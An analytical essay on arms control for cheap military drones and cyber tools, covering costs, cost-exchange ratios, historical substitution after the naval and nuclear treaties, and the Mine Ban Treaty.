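# Arms Control for Cheap Military AI and Cyber Weapons

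## Cheap weapons and the aims of arms control

Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit the making, possession, transfer or use of weapons. Its modern theory dates from around 1960, when strategists in the United States and Britain sought ways to keep nuclear deterrence stable. Most of the treaties that followed covered missiles, bombers, warships and tanks, which were few, costly and easy to see. Armed drones, the software that steers them and the tools of cyberattack are cheap and numerous, and much of what goes into them is also sold to civilians. Designing limits on them requires knowing what arms control is meant to achieve and how much these weapons cost.

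### Aims and kinds of limit

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the standard list of aims in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms control should make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. These aims can conflict, because a treaty that saves money by cutting defences may tempt an attacker. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, distinguishes three motives that governments bring to arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. Between the world wars, for example, the United States and Britain imposed a 10-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan. According to the essay, successful agreements in the past served several motives at once.

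Stability arms control restricts weapons that favour the attacker and permits those that favour the defender. Small drones are hard to classify this way. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers using its onboard camera, often to carry explosives into a target. Yehor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, credits these drones with shrinking Russian assault groups from 30–50 soldiers to 2–4, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* of November 2026. If Firsov is right, FPV drones help an army hold its line, and limiting them could make attack easier. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, thinks the question of whether drones favour offence or defence is the wrong one, because cheap drones make it dangerous for either side to gather its forces in one place.

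Negotiators can choose from five main kinds of limit. A ban removes a class of weapon, as the 1987 INF Treaty did for American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A numerical ceiling permits the weapon but caps the count, as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty did for battleships. Rules on use restrict what armed forces may do with their weapons without limiting stocks. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession. Transfer controls govern who may receive a weapon, and the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty requires states to assess the risks before they export. Under transparency measures, governments declare what they hold or sell, without any cap, so that rivals have less reason to arm against an imagined threat. Many have done this since the 1990s through the UN Register of Conventional Arms.

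Bans, ceilings and rules on use require different evidence. Finding one banned missile is enough to prove a violation, but inspectors enforcing a ceiling have to know the total number of weapons. Enforcing a rule on use may require investigators to reconstruct an attack from wreckage.

### Unit cost, development cost and force cost

Unit cost is the price of one more weapon. Development cost is what the maker spends before the first one works. Total force cost takes in both, along with the people, spare parts and infrastructure that keep the weapons in service:

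*total force cost = development + (unit cost × number bought) + operation and support*

A state can sometimes avoid much of the development cost by copying a design that another state has already paid for. The American LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System) is a one-way attack drone, a longer-range uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself when it strikes. According to a March 2026 report by FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, the LUCAS derives from Iran's Shahed-136, reportedly from one that Ukrainian forces had recovered.

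Cheap weapons are expensive in bulk, which bears on the middle term of the formula. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme set aside $1 billion for about 340,000 small attack drones over two years, an average of roughly $2,900 each. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) describes a plan to start with 30,000 drones at $5,000 each and finish with an order of 150,000 at $2,300 each. Ukraine spends far more. Its 2025 state budget for domestically made drones was about $18.5 billion, with some $5 billion added in July, according to the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw (OSW, 2025). The Pentagon has requested more than $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons together for fiscal 2027 (DefenseScoop, 2026).

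The cost of cheap drones adds up even for a single brigade. OSW estimated that a Ukrainian brigade needs around 2,500 FPV drones a month. At $400 each, they cost $1 million a month, or $12 million a year, for one type of munition in one unit. Schelling and Halperin's third aim, reducing the cost of preparing for war, therefore still applies to cheap weapons, although a treaty saves money only if governments do not spend it on something else.

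Drones vary widely in price. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* describes pilotless jet fighters projected to cost tens of millions of dollars each. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) cites an Army request of $20.04 million for 40 "launched effects" drones, or about $501,000 each. Congress has considered writing a price range into law for "attritable" aircraft, meaning those a commander can accept losing.

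### Prices and output in 2026

Ukrainian FPV drones sell for a few hundred dollars. Just Security gives a range of $300 to $400, and *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) describes one at the top of that range. Larger or better-equipped models cost more. Vector's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026) puts ten-inch drones at 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias, roughly $240 to $840 at the exchange rate implied by OSW's 2025 figures. The American programme, which buys American-made drones, will still pay several times the basic Ukrainian price in its last and cheapest round.

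Output is harder to pin down, because officials count different things. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* gives a capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones a year as of 2026. Firsov estimates actual production this year at 8 to 9 million, excluding bombers, winged drones and interceptors. Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, reports President Zelensky's figure of 10 million drones a year and his target of 20 million. But a deputy defence minister gave a plan of 7 million military drones for 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Output has clearly risen. Just Security traces FPV production from 3,000–5,000 in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025. Deliveries through the defence ministry's procurement agency have since run at almost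 3.7 times the previous year's level, as Powers (2026) reported in October in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. For Russia, RBC-Ukraine relays a Ukrainian intelligence figure of 7.3 million FPV drones planned for 2026, which should be given a wide margin of error because it is an enemy's estimate of planned output.

One-way attack drones cost about a hundred times as much and number in the tens of thousands. A Shahed cost $193,000 in 2023, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine ramps up mass production of low-cost Shahed alternative* (2025). Russia has since simplified the design and builds its own version, the Geran, for which Ukrainian analysts cited by UNITED24 Media consider $50,000 to $70,000 realistic. Those figures come from Russia's opponents and predate 2026. The price of the American LUCAS is better documented. A Pentagon fact sheet of March 2026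 put it at $10,000 to $55,000, a range too wide to show what a typical buyer pays. The Pentagon planned that month to mass-produce the drone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). By November it had sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to its Middle East command during the year, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), but the announcement did not separate the LUCAS from other models.

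Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight, so it can still hit if the pilot loses the radio link. Makers can add it to an FPV drone as a small camera-and-processor module. Davis notes that low-cost drones in Ukraine already use it, though limited battery power has kept most of the heavier image analysis on the ground. Reliable public prices for the modules are scarce, but a buyer can calculate the most a module is worth. If a drone costs *u* and hits with probability *p*, and a module costing *m* raises that probability to *q*, the module lowers the cost per hit as long as *m* is less than *u*(*q*/*p* − 1). For example, a module that doubles a $400 drone's hit rate from 10% to 20% pays for itself at any price below $400.

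The trade site DroneXL (2026) compares an FPV drone with a $10 million armoured vehicle, a reasonable round figure for a modern tank. The same money buys 25,000 FPV drones at $400 each. An air-defence interceptor also costs millions. FlightGlobal prices the PAC-3, which American Patriot batteries fire, at $4–7 million, depending on the buyer.

| Weapon | Price of one | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
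| FPV drone, Ukraine | $300–400 | 8–9 million in 2026 (estimate) | Just Security; RBC-Ukraine |
| Small attack drone, US | $5,000, falling to $2,300 | About 340,000 over two years (plan) | Lopez |
| Interceptor drone, Ukraine | Under $2,000 | No figure | Powers |
| FP-1 one-way attack drone, Ukraine | About $55,000 | About 100 a day (2025) | RBC-Ukraine |
| Geran one-way attack drone, Russia | $50,000–70,000 (estimate) | Up to 5,500 a month | UNITED24 Media; FlightGlobal |
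| LUCAS one-way attack drone, US | $10,000–55,000 | Over 1,300 one-way drones of all models sent to the Middle East in 2026 | FlightGlobal; Seapower Magazine |
| PAC-3 interceptor, US | $4–7 million | About 600 a year | FlightGlobal |
| Tank or similar vehicle | About $10 million | No figure | DroneXL |

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio compares what an attacker spends with what the defender spends to stop the attack. If one Geran costs $60,000, the middle of the estimated range, and one PAC-3 costs $4 million, the bottom of its range, the defender spends about $67 for every dollar the attacker spends. Stocks matter as much as money, because one month of Geran production at the reported peak exceeds nine years of PAC-3 deliveries at the current rate.

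With a cheaper interceptor, the cost ratio favours the defender. The Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, reports that the interceptor drones it funds cost under $2,000 and bring down Gerans. At $2,000 the ratio is 30 to 1 in the defender's favour, and it is still 6 to 1 if each kill takes five interceptors. The ratio therefore depends on which weapons are compared and when. A negotiator who treats 1 to 67 as permanent may end up limiting a weapon that defenders are already learning to defeat cheaply.

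The calculation also omits the value of the target and the standing cost of being ready. A $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a power station. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that a layered defence against small drones would cost about $74 million for one military base, plus $5 million a year to support. Over a five-year service life, the total would be $99 million, enough to buy nearly 250,000 FPV drones. Equipping 100 bases would cost $7.4 billion, and the attacker needs to threaten only some of them.

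The attacker's costs also need careful counting, because many drones miss. Davis calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs the same as 130 FPV drones. At a success rate of one in ten, those drones would still score 13 hits. This comparison favours the missile by assuming that it always hits, but it also favours the drones by assuming that each one that hits does as much damage as a Javelin.

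### Why cyber tools are different

For cyber tools, the unit-cost term in the formula is almost zero because another copy costs almost nothing to make. A ceiling on the number of copies would therefore be meaningless. The remaining costs are in development and operation. An exploit, meaning code or a method that uses a software flaw to gain access or control, can take skilled people months to develop, although AI is reducing that labour. Developers have to find the flaw and build a reliable tool, and operators have to get into each target and keep staff and servers running. Flaws that defenders do not yet know about are scarce, and once defenders repair one, every copy of the exploit stops working against the repaired machines, whereas shooting down one drone leaves the rest of the stockpile usable.

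### What low unit cost changes

Low prices lead first to large numbers of weapons, which make even small counting errors important. At 8 million FPV drones a year, an inspector who undercounts by 1 per cent misses 80,000, enough to supply one brigade for 32 months by OSW's estimate. Public figures for Ukraine's output in 2026 already differ by far more than 1 per cent, even though Ukraine advertises its production.

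Low prices also let many more groups acquire weapons. The Cipher Brief's *Cheap Drones, Expensive Consequences* lists the Houthis in Yemen, Hezbollah in Lebanon and Islamic State among the armed groups that have used drones. Paddy Ginn, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes a gang dropping bombs from drones during a 2025 police raid in Rio de Janeiro. Ginn also cites an Italian prosecutor's warning in July 2026 that mafia groups were buying drones from the black market of the war in Ukraine. None of these groups would sign a treaty between states, so a government that gave up its own drones would still have to defend against theirs.

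Finally, production may leave few visible signs. More than 160 companies make FPV drones in Ukraine, some of them small, and a workshop can lawfully buy the motors, batteries and flight controllers from separate suppliers. Production of larger drones is easier to find for now. Russia, for example, makes its Geran drones at a known factory in Yelabuga. But the Pentagon has given Machina, a California robotics company, $9 million to prove that it can build the LUCAS at remote locations in factories the size of a shipping container, according to *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026). If that works, even a drone with a range of 800 kilometres may no longer need a factory that satellites can identify.

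## How limits on expensive weapons moved states to other weapons

When a treaty limits one weapon, governments often shift the money to one it doesn't cover. This substitution can undo much of what the treaty was supposed to achieve. Treaty designers who foresee the substitute can widen the limit to cover it, accept it, or drop the proposed limit before anyone signs. The best evidence comes from the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and the American–Soviet nuclear agreements that began in 1972. In both series, negotiators had to decide at later talks how to deal with the substitutes.

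### Cruisers, submarines and torpedo boats

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited aircraft carriers and capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It capped total capital ship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a navy could build as many of them as it liked.

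The 10,000-ton maximum became the normal size for a new heavy cruiser, and submarines grew in range and speed. France and Japan took particular advantage of the missing limits to make up for having fewer battleships, according to the publisher's summary of Pen and Sword's *Warships After London*. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who found that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships and made them faster and more heavily gunned than American ones.

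Some of this would have happened without a treaty. Costlow also shows that all three leading navies were already short of money for battleships. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, admitted that his country had no chance of building its planned fleet. The treaty therefore explains the design of cruisers better than it explains the halt in battleship building.

The treaty itself also allowed each party to save money by converting two capital ships due for scrapping into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga. Twenty years later, carriers mattered more in the Pacific war than the battleships the negotiators had focused on.

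The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, extended the ceilings to the ships that had become substitutes for those already limited. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, the British Empire 15 and Japan 12, and it capped their tonnage of light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan received 105,500 tons of destroyers, against 150,000 for each of the other two. The treaty also broadened the definition of an aircraft carrier to cover carriers of any size. The 1922 definition had started at 10,000 tons, and Japan had since laid down a carrier, the Ryūjō, designed to weigh less than that.

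The negotiators did not want to count every patrol boat, so they exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Italy, France, Britain and Japan later designed ships to fit the exemption.

Japan's Chidori class, first laid down in 1931, was the most ambitious of the exempt designs. The navy called the ships torpedo boats, but planned to give each one half the armament of a large destroyer on a standard displacement of 535 tons. Standard displacement leaves out fuel, so a Chidori could weigh 738 tons fully loaded and still be exempt. The 20 ships the navy planned would have totaled 10,700 tons, equal to about a tenth of Japan's destroyer allowance, but would not have counted against it.

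Weapons made up 22.7 per cent of the design's displacement, and trials showed that the first ship was overweight and top-heavy. The builders added bulges to the hulls and carried on. On 12 March 1934 one of the ships, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm 16 days after completion. Rescuers saved 13 of the 113 crew.

The navy reviewed the stability of all its recent designs and found problems in cruisers, destroyers and the Ryūjō. It rebuilt the four Chidoris with smaller guns, half as many torpedo tubes and added ballast, which cut their range from 3,000 nautical miles to 1,600. It cancelled the other 16 and ordered the 840-ton Ōtori class instead. A fast ship of that size with torpedoes no longer qualified for the exemption, so it counted as a destroyer. Japan completed eight, three of them before the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

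The Chidori class is the clearest case of substitution in the naval record, because the design makes little sense without the 600-ton threshold. It also shows that a threshold can disadvantage a state that tries to stay just under it, since Japan could not fit the weapons it wanted into a safe ship of that size. This constraint may matter less for drones, because their cameras, processors and batteries keep getting smaller or better for their weight, while steel and guns do not shrink much from year to year.

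### The 1936 treaty and its escalator clauses

The third naval treaty, the 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, closed several of these gaps. Its parties had to declare any new torpedo-armed warship above 100 tons, whereas the 1930 exemption had covered ships of up to 600 tons. They also agreed not to build any new gun-armed warship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons before 1943. Prohibiting such a wide range of sizes prevents a navy from gradually enlarging its cruisers into small battleships.

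But the treaty dropped the ceilings on total tonnage. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, told the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue them. Japan had walked out after failing to win equal limits. Davis argued that a looser treaty might last longer, since Japan had denounced the Washington Treaty for its rigidity.

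The looseness came mainly from escalator clauses, which raise or suspend a limit when someone else builds past it. The 1930 treaty already had a simple one. If a country outside the ceilings built enough to threaten a party's security, that party could add tonnage, and the others could add in proportion. The 1936 treaty had several, with different triggers:

- **Gun size.** The limit for battleships was 14 inches. It would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 treaty failed to accept it by 1 April 1937.
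- **Outsiders' ships.** If a country outside the treaty built or ordered a battleship, carrier or submarine above the limits, each party could depart from them as far as it judged necessary. It first had to give its reasons and consult the others, and normally wait three months.
- **Cruisers.** If any country's cruiser building materially affected a party's security, that party could resume building cruisers of up to 10,000 tons. The others could then do the same.
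- **Other changes.** A party could alter its building programme for the year after a change of circumstances, but building by another party within the limits did not count as one.

Escalator clauses mostly protected the parties against countries that had stayed outside the treaty. If a party shifted its money to a permitted type of ship, its rivals gained no right to respond unless the ships were cruisers. A modern escalator clause meant to address substitution would have to name the likely substitutes in advance, as the cruiser clause did.

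Japan never accepted the limit on gun size, so the limit rose to 16 inches. The United States fitted the larger guns to its two North Carolina-class battleships, although their armour could not withstand shells of that size. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its new ships, including the King George V and the Prince of Wales, since a redesign would have delayed them by about 18 months, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. The clause immediately allowed both governments to use larger guns, but their designers could not make much use of it at short notice. The limit on battleship size did not rise automatically, so the parties had to negotiate a new one of 45,000 tons in 1938.

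### Missile launchers, warheads and cruise missiles

SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, ended in May 1972 with a freeze on American and Soviet launchers for long-range ballistic missiles. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines from satellites. The freeze did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and the United States had already begun deploying MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile strike several separate targets.

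Two years later, at Vladivostok, the two governments agreed on the outline of a successor. Each could have 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Firmage and Henry, in *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975), calculated how many warheads this allowed the Soviet Union, which had 1,410 land-based missiles with one warhead each. If it replaced 1,320 of them with MIRVed missiles, it could have 6,700 or more warheads by 1985 without adding launchers, which implies about five warheads on each new missile. This was a projection of what the rules allowed, but it shows that a launcher ceiling does little to restrain a state that can put more warheads on each launcher.

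Negotiators responded in steps. The Vladivostok outline counted a missile as carrying multiple warheads if any missile of its type had ever been tested with them, so that inspectors would not need to look inside each one. Major cuts in both warheads and launchers came only with the START I treaty of 1991, 19 years after SALT I.

The gap may have been partly deliberate. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, describes recent scholarship arguing that the United States used SALT to hold down Soviet numbers while leaving its own lead in high technology unconstrained. Cameron finds the same approach in START. If this reading is right, one party sometimes wants the substitute, and treaty designers should ask who benefits from each gap before treating it as a drafting error. The benefit may not last. Firmage and Henry worried in 1975 that the larger Soviet missiles would eventually carry more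 warheads than the American ones.

The long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar, appeared within a month of SALT I. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) traces the American programme to two Pentagon officials. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to show that the United States would match the Soviet build-up, and his research director, John Foster, worried that Soviet defences might shoot down ballistic warheads. Huisken thinks neither had a convincing case for the weapon. American officials also wanted it for bargaining. The Soviet Union had refused to discuss its own naval cruise missiles, and they thought a comparable American weapon would persuade it to do so.

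The cruise missile had begun as a bargaining chip, but by the mid-1970s the armed forces wanted to keep it. It was also hard to limit because nobody could reliably tell its range or warhead type from the outside. From September 1977, negotiators in the second round of talks, SALT II, worked with a counting rule that allowed each state 1,320 vehicles with multiple weapons, of which at most 1,200 could be ballistic missiles. The other 120 could only be bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles.

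Huisken argues that this rule virtually assured that the Soviet Union would modernise its bombers and equip them with cruise missiles. Henry Kissinger had predicted after Vladivostok that the Soviet Union would probably give up its bombers. In February 1979, American officials revealed that it was testing an air-launched cruise missile. But Huisken himself dates the Soviet commitment to 1975 or 1976, before the rule existed, so the rule may have reinforced the decision but cannot have caused it.

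A separate protocol to the SALT II treaty of 1979 would have banned the deployment of ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, but only until the end of 1981. The United States never ratified the treaty.

The ban in the 1987 INF Treaty covered missiles launched from the ground, but not from ships, submarines or aircraft. The American ground-launched cruise missile had the same engine and guidance system as the sea- and air-launched versions. The United States destroyed the ground version and kept the sea version, the Tomahawk. The Tomahawk existed before the treaty, but the treaty made the remaining versions more valuable.

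The parties never extended the INF Treaty to ships and aircraft. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of fielding a banned ground-launched missile. Costlow suggests that New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, may have led Russia to put more effort into intermediate-range missiles and short-range nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but Costlow offers no evidence from Russian planning, and Russia had other reasons to want missiles that could reach targets across Europe and Asia.

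### Cheaper substitutes and better ones

States sometimes respond to a limit on one weapon by building larger numbers of a cheaper one, and sometimes by putting more capability into each weapon the treaty lets them keep. How the limit counts weapons helps predict which they will do. A limit that exempts weapons below a certain size, such as 600 tons, encourages states to build weapons just under that size, while a cap on the number of launchers encourages them to get more out of each one.

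| What the agreement limited | What states built or kept | Cheaper or better | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and carriers (1922) | Heavy cruisers and submarines | Cheaper than battleships; better than earlier cruisers | Ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines (1930) |
| Destroyers (1930) | Torpedo boats under 600 tons | Cheaper | Declarations for torpedo-armed ships above 100 tons (1936) |
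| Ballistic missile launchers (1972) | Several warheads on each missile | Better | Cuts in warheads (1991) |
| Ballistic missile launchers (1972) | Long-range cruise missiles | Better than older cruise missiles; cheaper than bombers | Counting rule for bombers that carry them (1977 proposal) |
| Ground-launched missiles (1987) | Air- and sea-launched missiles | Similar missile, different launcher | None in the INF Treaty |

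Negotiators can respond to cheaper substitutes by lowering the threshold or widening the category, though this leaves more objects to count. If states switch to better weapons instead, negotiators have to limit a quality such as warheads per missile, accuracy or range, which is usually harder to observe than a ship or a silo.

Limits on drones could lead states to improve the drones they are allowed and, at the same time, to build more of the kinds that aren't limited. A ceiling of 100,000 armed drones would give a state good reason to fit each one with a larger charge and better guidance. A treaty that counted only drones above five kilograms would lead states to build many just under that weight, much as makers already design drones to stay below export thresholds.

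### What a ban removes from a fixed budget

The effect of a ban depends on the gap between the banned weapon and the next best one. Suppose a government spends a fixed military budget on whatever gives the most military effect. The best weapon yields 100 units of effect for that budget and the next best yields 70, so a ban on the best one removes 30 units. If the next best yields 95, the same ban removes only 5.

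In general, if the best weapon yields *e*₁ units and the best one still allowed yields *e*₂, then

*share of effect removed = 1 − e*₂*/e*₁

The government can also restore the lost effect by spending more. To get back to 100 units, it has to raise its budget by about 43 per cent if the substitute weapon yields 70, and by about 5 per cent if it yields 95. A ban that leaves a determined rival with a much less effective substitute therefore weakens it only if it cannot or will not pay the difference. If it does pay, the treaty has made preparing for war more expensive, whereas Schelling and Halperin's third aim was to make it less expensive.

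In *Mechanics of some limited disarmament measures*, a RAND Corporation paper, Ferguson (1961) applied economic reasoning of this kind to arms control. Ferguson concluded that a measure has more effect the more broadly it defines the weapons it limits. Narrow measures can still be worthwhile if one agreement makes the next easier to reach, and they reinforce one another under restricted conditions. Ferguson also held that banning a weapon that goes unused because it is inefficient may still have some expected effect.

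A third weapon in the example shows how this works. Let weapon A yield 100 units, weapon B 95 and weapon C 40.

| Ban | Best weapon left | Effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| A only | B (95) | 5 |
| B only | A (100) | 0 |
| A and B | C (40) | 60 |

A ban on A alone removes 5 units. A ban on B alone removes none, because nobody would buy B while A is available. Together the bans remove 60 units, so once A is banned, banning B removes another 55. If negotiators think that a ban on A has an even chance of leading to a ban on B, the expected effect of banning A is half of 60 plus half of 5, or 32.5 units, compared with 5 if they consider that ban alone.

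The naval conferences followed this sequence, moving from battleships in 1922 to cruisers, destroyers and submarines in 1930. The process then broke down. Japan had left by 1936, and the wider ceilings lapsed at the end of that year. A government that accepts a weak first ban because a second is supposed to follow takes the risk that its rival will not cooperate later.

The arithmetic makes the strong assumptions that the budget is fixed, that the government knows how well each weapon works, and that it can switch at once without paying for new factories or training. Real armed forces also buy a mixture of weapons. If a government spends all its money on weapon B, the last units may have fewer good targets than the first, so it may lose more than 5 from a ban on A. Military effect is also not a single quantity. A submarine can sink a battleship, but it cannot bombard a coast as a battleship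 can.

### How limits can speed up innovation

The budget example assumes a fixed list of weapons. In 1981, the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, writing about treaties like SALT, considered what happens when a government can also pay to develop new ones. They modelled defence bureaucracies that choose between buying existing weapons and funding research on new ones. If a treaty caps existing weapons but not research, research becomes the more attractive use of money. They proved two theorems giving conditions under which limits lead to new weapons technology and to higher military spending. They thought such treaties would generally speed up the race for better weapons and could leave both countries less secure.

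Whether a limit on one weapon moves money to another depends largely on who controls the savings. Suppose a defence ministry has $10 billion, and spends $8 billion on existing missiles and $2 billion on research. A treaty then limits its missile spending to $5 billion. If the ministry keeps the other $3 billion, it can raise research spending to $5 billion. If the legislature takes the money back, research stays at $2 billion. Domestic politics determines who gets the money, and treaties rarely address this. Total spending can rise later if the research produces a weapon that the ministry wants to buy in quantity.

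American policy after SALT I fits the model fairly well. Laird recommended that Congress fund faster work on the Trident submarine missile, along with the new cruise missile. But his stated reason was the Soviet build-up, which would have worried the Pentagon even without a treaty. MIRVs are even weaker evidence, because the United States was already deploying them before it signed SALT I.

The mechanism could be stronger for drones than for missiles, because useful drone research costs so little. The Ukrainian brigade described earlier spends about $12 million a year on FPV drones. Halving that would free $6 million, enough to employ 40 software engineers at $150,000 each. The army could add their improvements to every drone it was still allowed to buy, at almost no extra cost per drone. A cap on drone numbers with no rule on guidance might therefore speed up the development of the autonomous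 weapons that many supporters of such a cap want to prevent.

### When a substitute is worth accepting

A limit can still succeed when states build something else, because the substitute may be weaker. The rebuilt Chidoris were slower than the ships Japan had wanted and had barely half the range. Heavy cruisers did not fully replace battleships either. Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann, who judged that Japan's 40 per cent inferiority in capital ships and carriers made a successful invasion of the eastern Pacific unlikely. Tiedemann thought the treaty also left Japan in control of East Asian waters, though mainly because the parties had promised not to fortify their Pacific islands.

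Costlow is more critical, arguing that the naval treaties and slow American and British rearmament gave Japan a reason to strike in 1941, before its rivals caught up. But much of that delay had other causes. In 1936 the United States did not plan to build up to the treaty limits until 1942, so the limits were not holding back American shipbuilding in those years.

A substitute may also be less dangerous, even if it is just as powerful. Schelling and Halperin wanted states to move towards weapons suited to retaliation rather than surprise attack. Missiles on submarines are hard to find and destroy, so their owner has less reason to fire early in a crisis. Firmage and Henry proposed encouraging this shift by phasing out land-based missiles while allowing more missile submarines. But MIRVs on land-based missiles made it more tempting to shoot first and more dangerous to wait, because one missile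 could now threaten several enemy silos.

Delaying a substitute weapon also has some value. The American cruise missile programme began in 1972, and its three main versions were still in development when Huisken wrote at the end of the decade. A limit that holds for eight years before a substitute arrives may help two rivals get through a dangerous period, or give them time to negotiate about the substitute. Governments should expect a shorter delay with small drones, since Ukraine's output grew from thousands to millions within three years.

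### What would replace cheap drones

Whether a limit on cheap drones resembles the example with a gap of 30 or the one with a gap of 5 depends mostly on how broad the limit is. If a narrow ban covers one type of FPV drone that costs $400, and another drone does the same job for $421, the same budget buys about 95 per cent as much effect. The substitute would have to cost $571 for the effect to fall to 70 per cent. Both prices are within the range given earlier for ten-inch FPV drones, so there is a good chance that a close substitute is already on sale. A workshop could probably make it from many of the same parts.

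A ban on all small armed drones would leave a much wider gap. The next best weapon might be a mortar, an artillery shell or an anti-tank missile. In the earlier Javelin comparison, one missile costs as much as 13 drone hits. If every hit counts the same, Javelins yield about 8 units for every 100 that drones yield for the same money, so the ban removes 92. If one Javelin hit is worth five drone hits, Javelins yield 38 and the ban removes 62. Both losses are well above 30. Artillery might narrow the gap, since it can do some of the same work and most armies already have it.

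Only the broad ban would therefore reduce military effect, but it is also the ban that states have most reason to refuse or break. An army that depends on drones to hold its line would have to give up most of what they provide and trust that its enemy was not hiding a few hundred thousand of them.

Limits on a single feature fall in between. If a treaty banned terminal guidance, an army could switch to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which Russia and Ukraine both use. Radio jamming does not affect these drones because the pilot's commands travel down the cable. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, which makes them worse in some conditions, but they may be good enough for many attacks. The switch would do little to reduce drone strikes, but a human pilot would still be steering the weapon when it hit, so the ban would succeed for those mainly concerned about software choosing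 whom to kill.

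## What happened when treaties limited weapons that were already cheap

Governments have also tried to limit weapons that were cheap from the start. They have banned anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, poison gas and blinding lasers, and agreed to trace small arms. Between the world wars they also set rules for submarines, which were cheap compared with battleships. Some of these agreements have lasted for decades, but one collapsed within a year of the start of a major war, so a low price alone does not determine whether a limit lasts.

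Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed past attempts at arms control to identify conditions for success. States have to want the limit, which depends on the weapon's military value weighed against how horrible they think it is. The limit also has to be workable, which requires a clear rule, forces that can obey it in practice, a way to see whether others comply, and a small enough number of states whose cooperation is essential. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important condition. Price is not on their list, although they note that widely available weapons are harder to control because more states have to agree.

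### Anti-personnel mines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near. UN estimates from the 1990s put the price of one at $3 to $30 and the cost of removing it at $300 to $1,000. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty, prohibits its parties from using, making, stockpiling or transferring these mines under any circumstances. Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear the mines from their land, and they cannot attach reservations when they join, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

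Whether the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits a mine depends on what sets it off. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, gives the example of the Russian MOB mine. The treaty allows the mine when a soldier detonates it by command but bans it when it is fitted with a tripwire or seismic fuse.

The Mine Ban Treaty has no inspectors. Parties report each year on their stocks and minefields, and a party that suspects another can ask it for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. Thailand did this in July 2025, after mines injured its soldiers on the border with Cambodia. Cambodia denied laying them and sent its reply in October. A British mine expert judged from photographs that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. But ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of Landmine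 Monitor attributed the mines on that border to unconfirmed actors.

The treaty has no inspectors, but 94 parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece missed its deadline in 2008 and Ukraine in 2010, and both still hold stocks. The treaty also lets parties keep some mines for training, and 62 do. Destroying mines in storage is far more efficient than digging them up. Clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). At that rate, they would need nearly 480 years to destroy 55 million.

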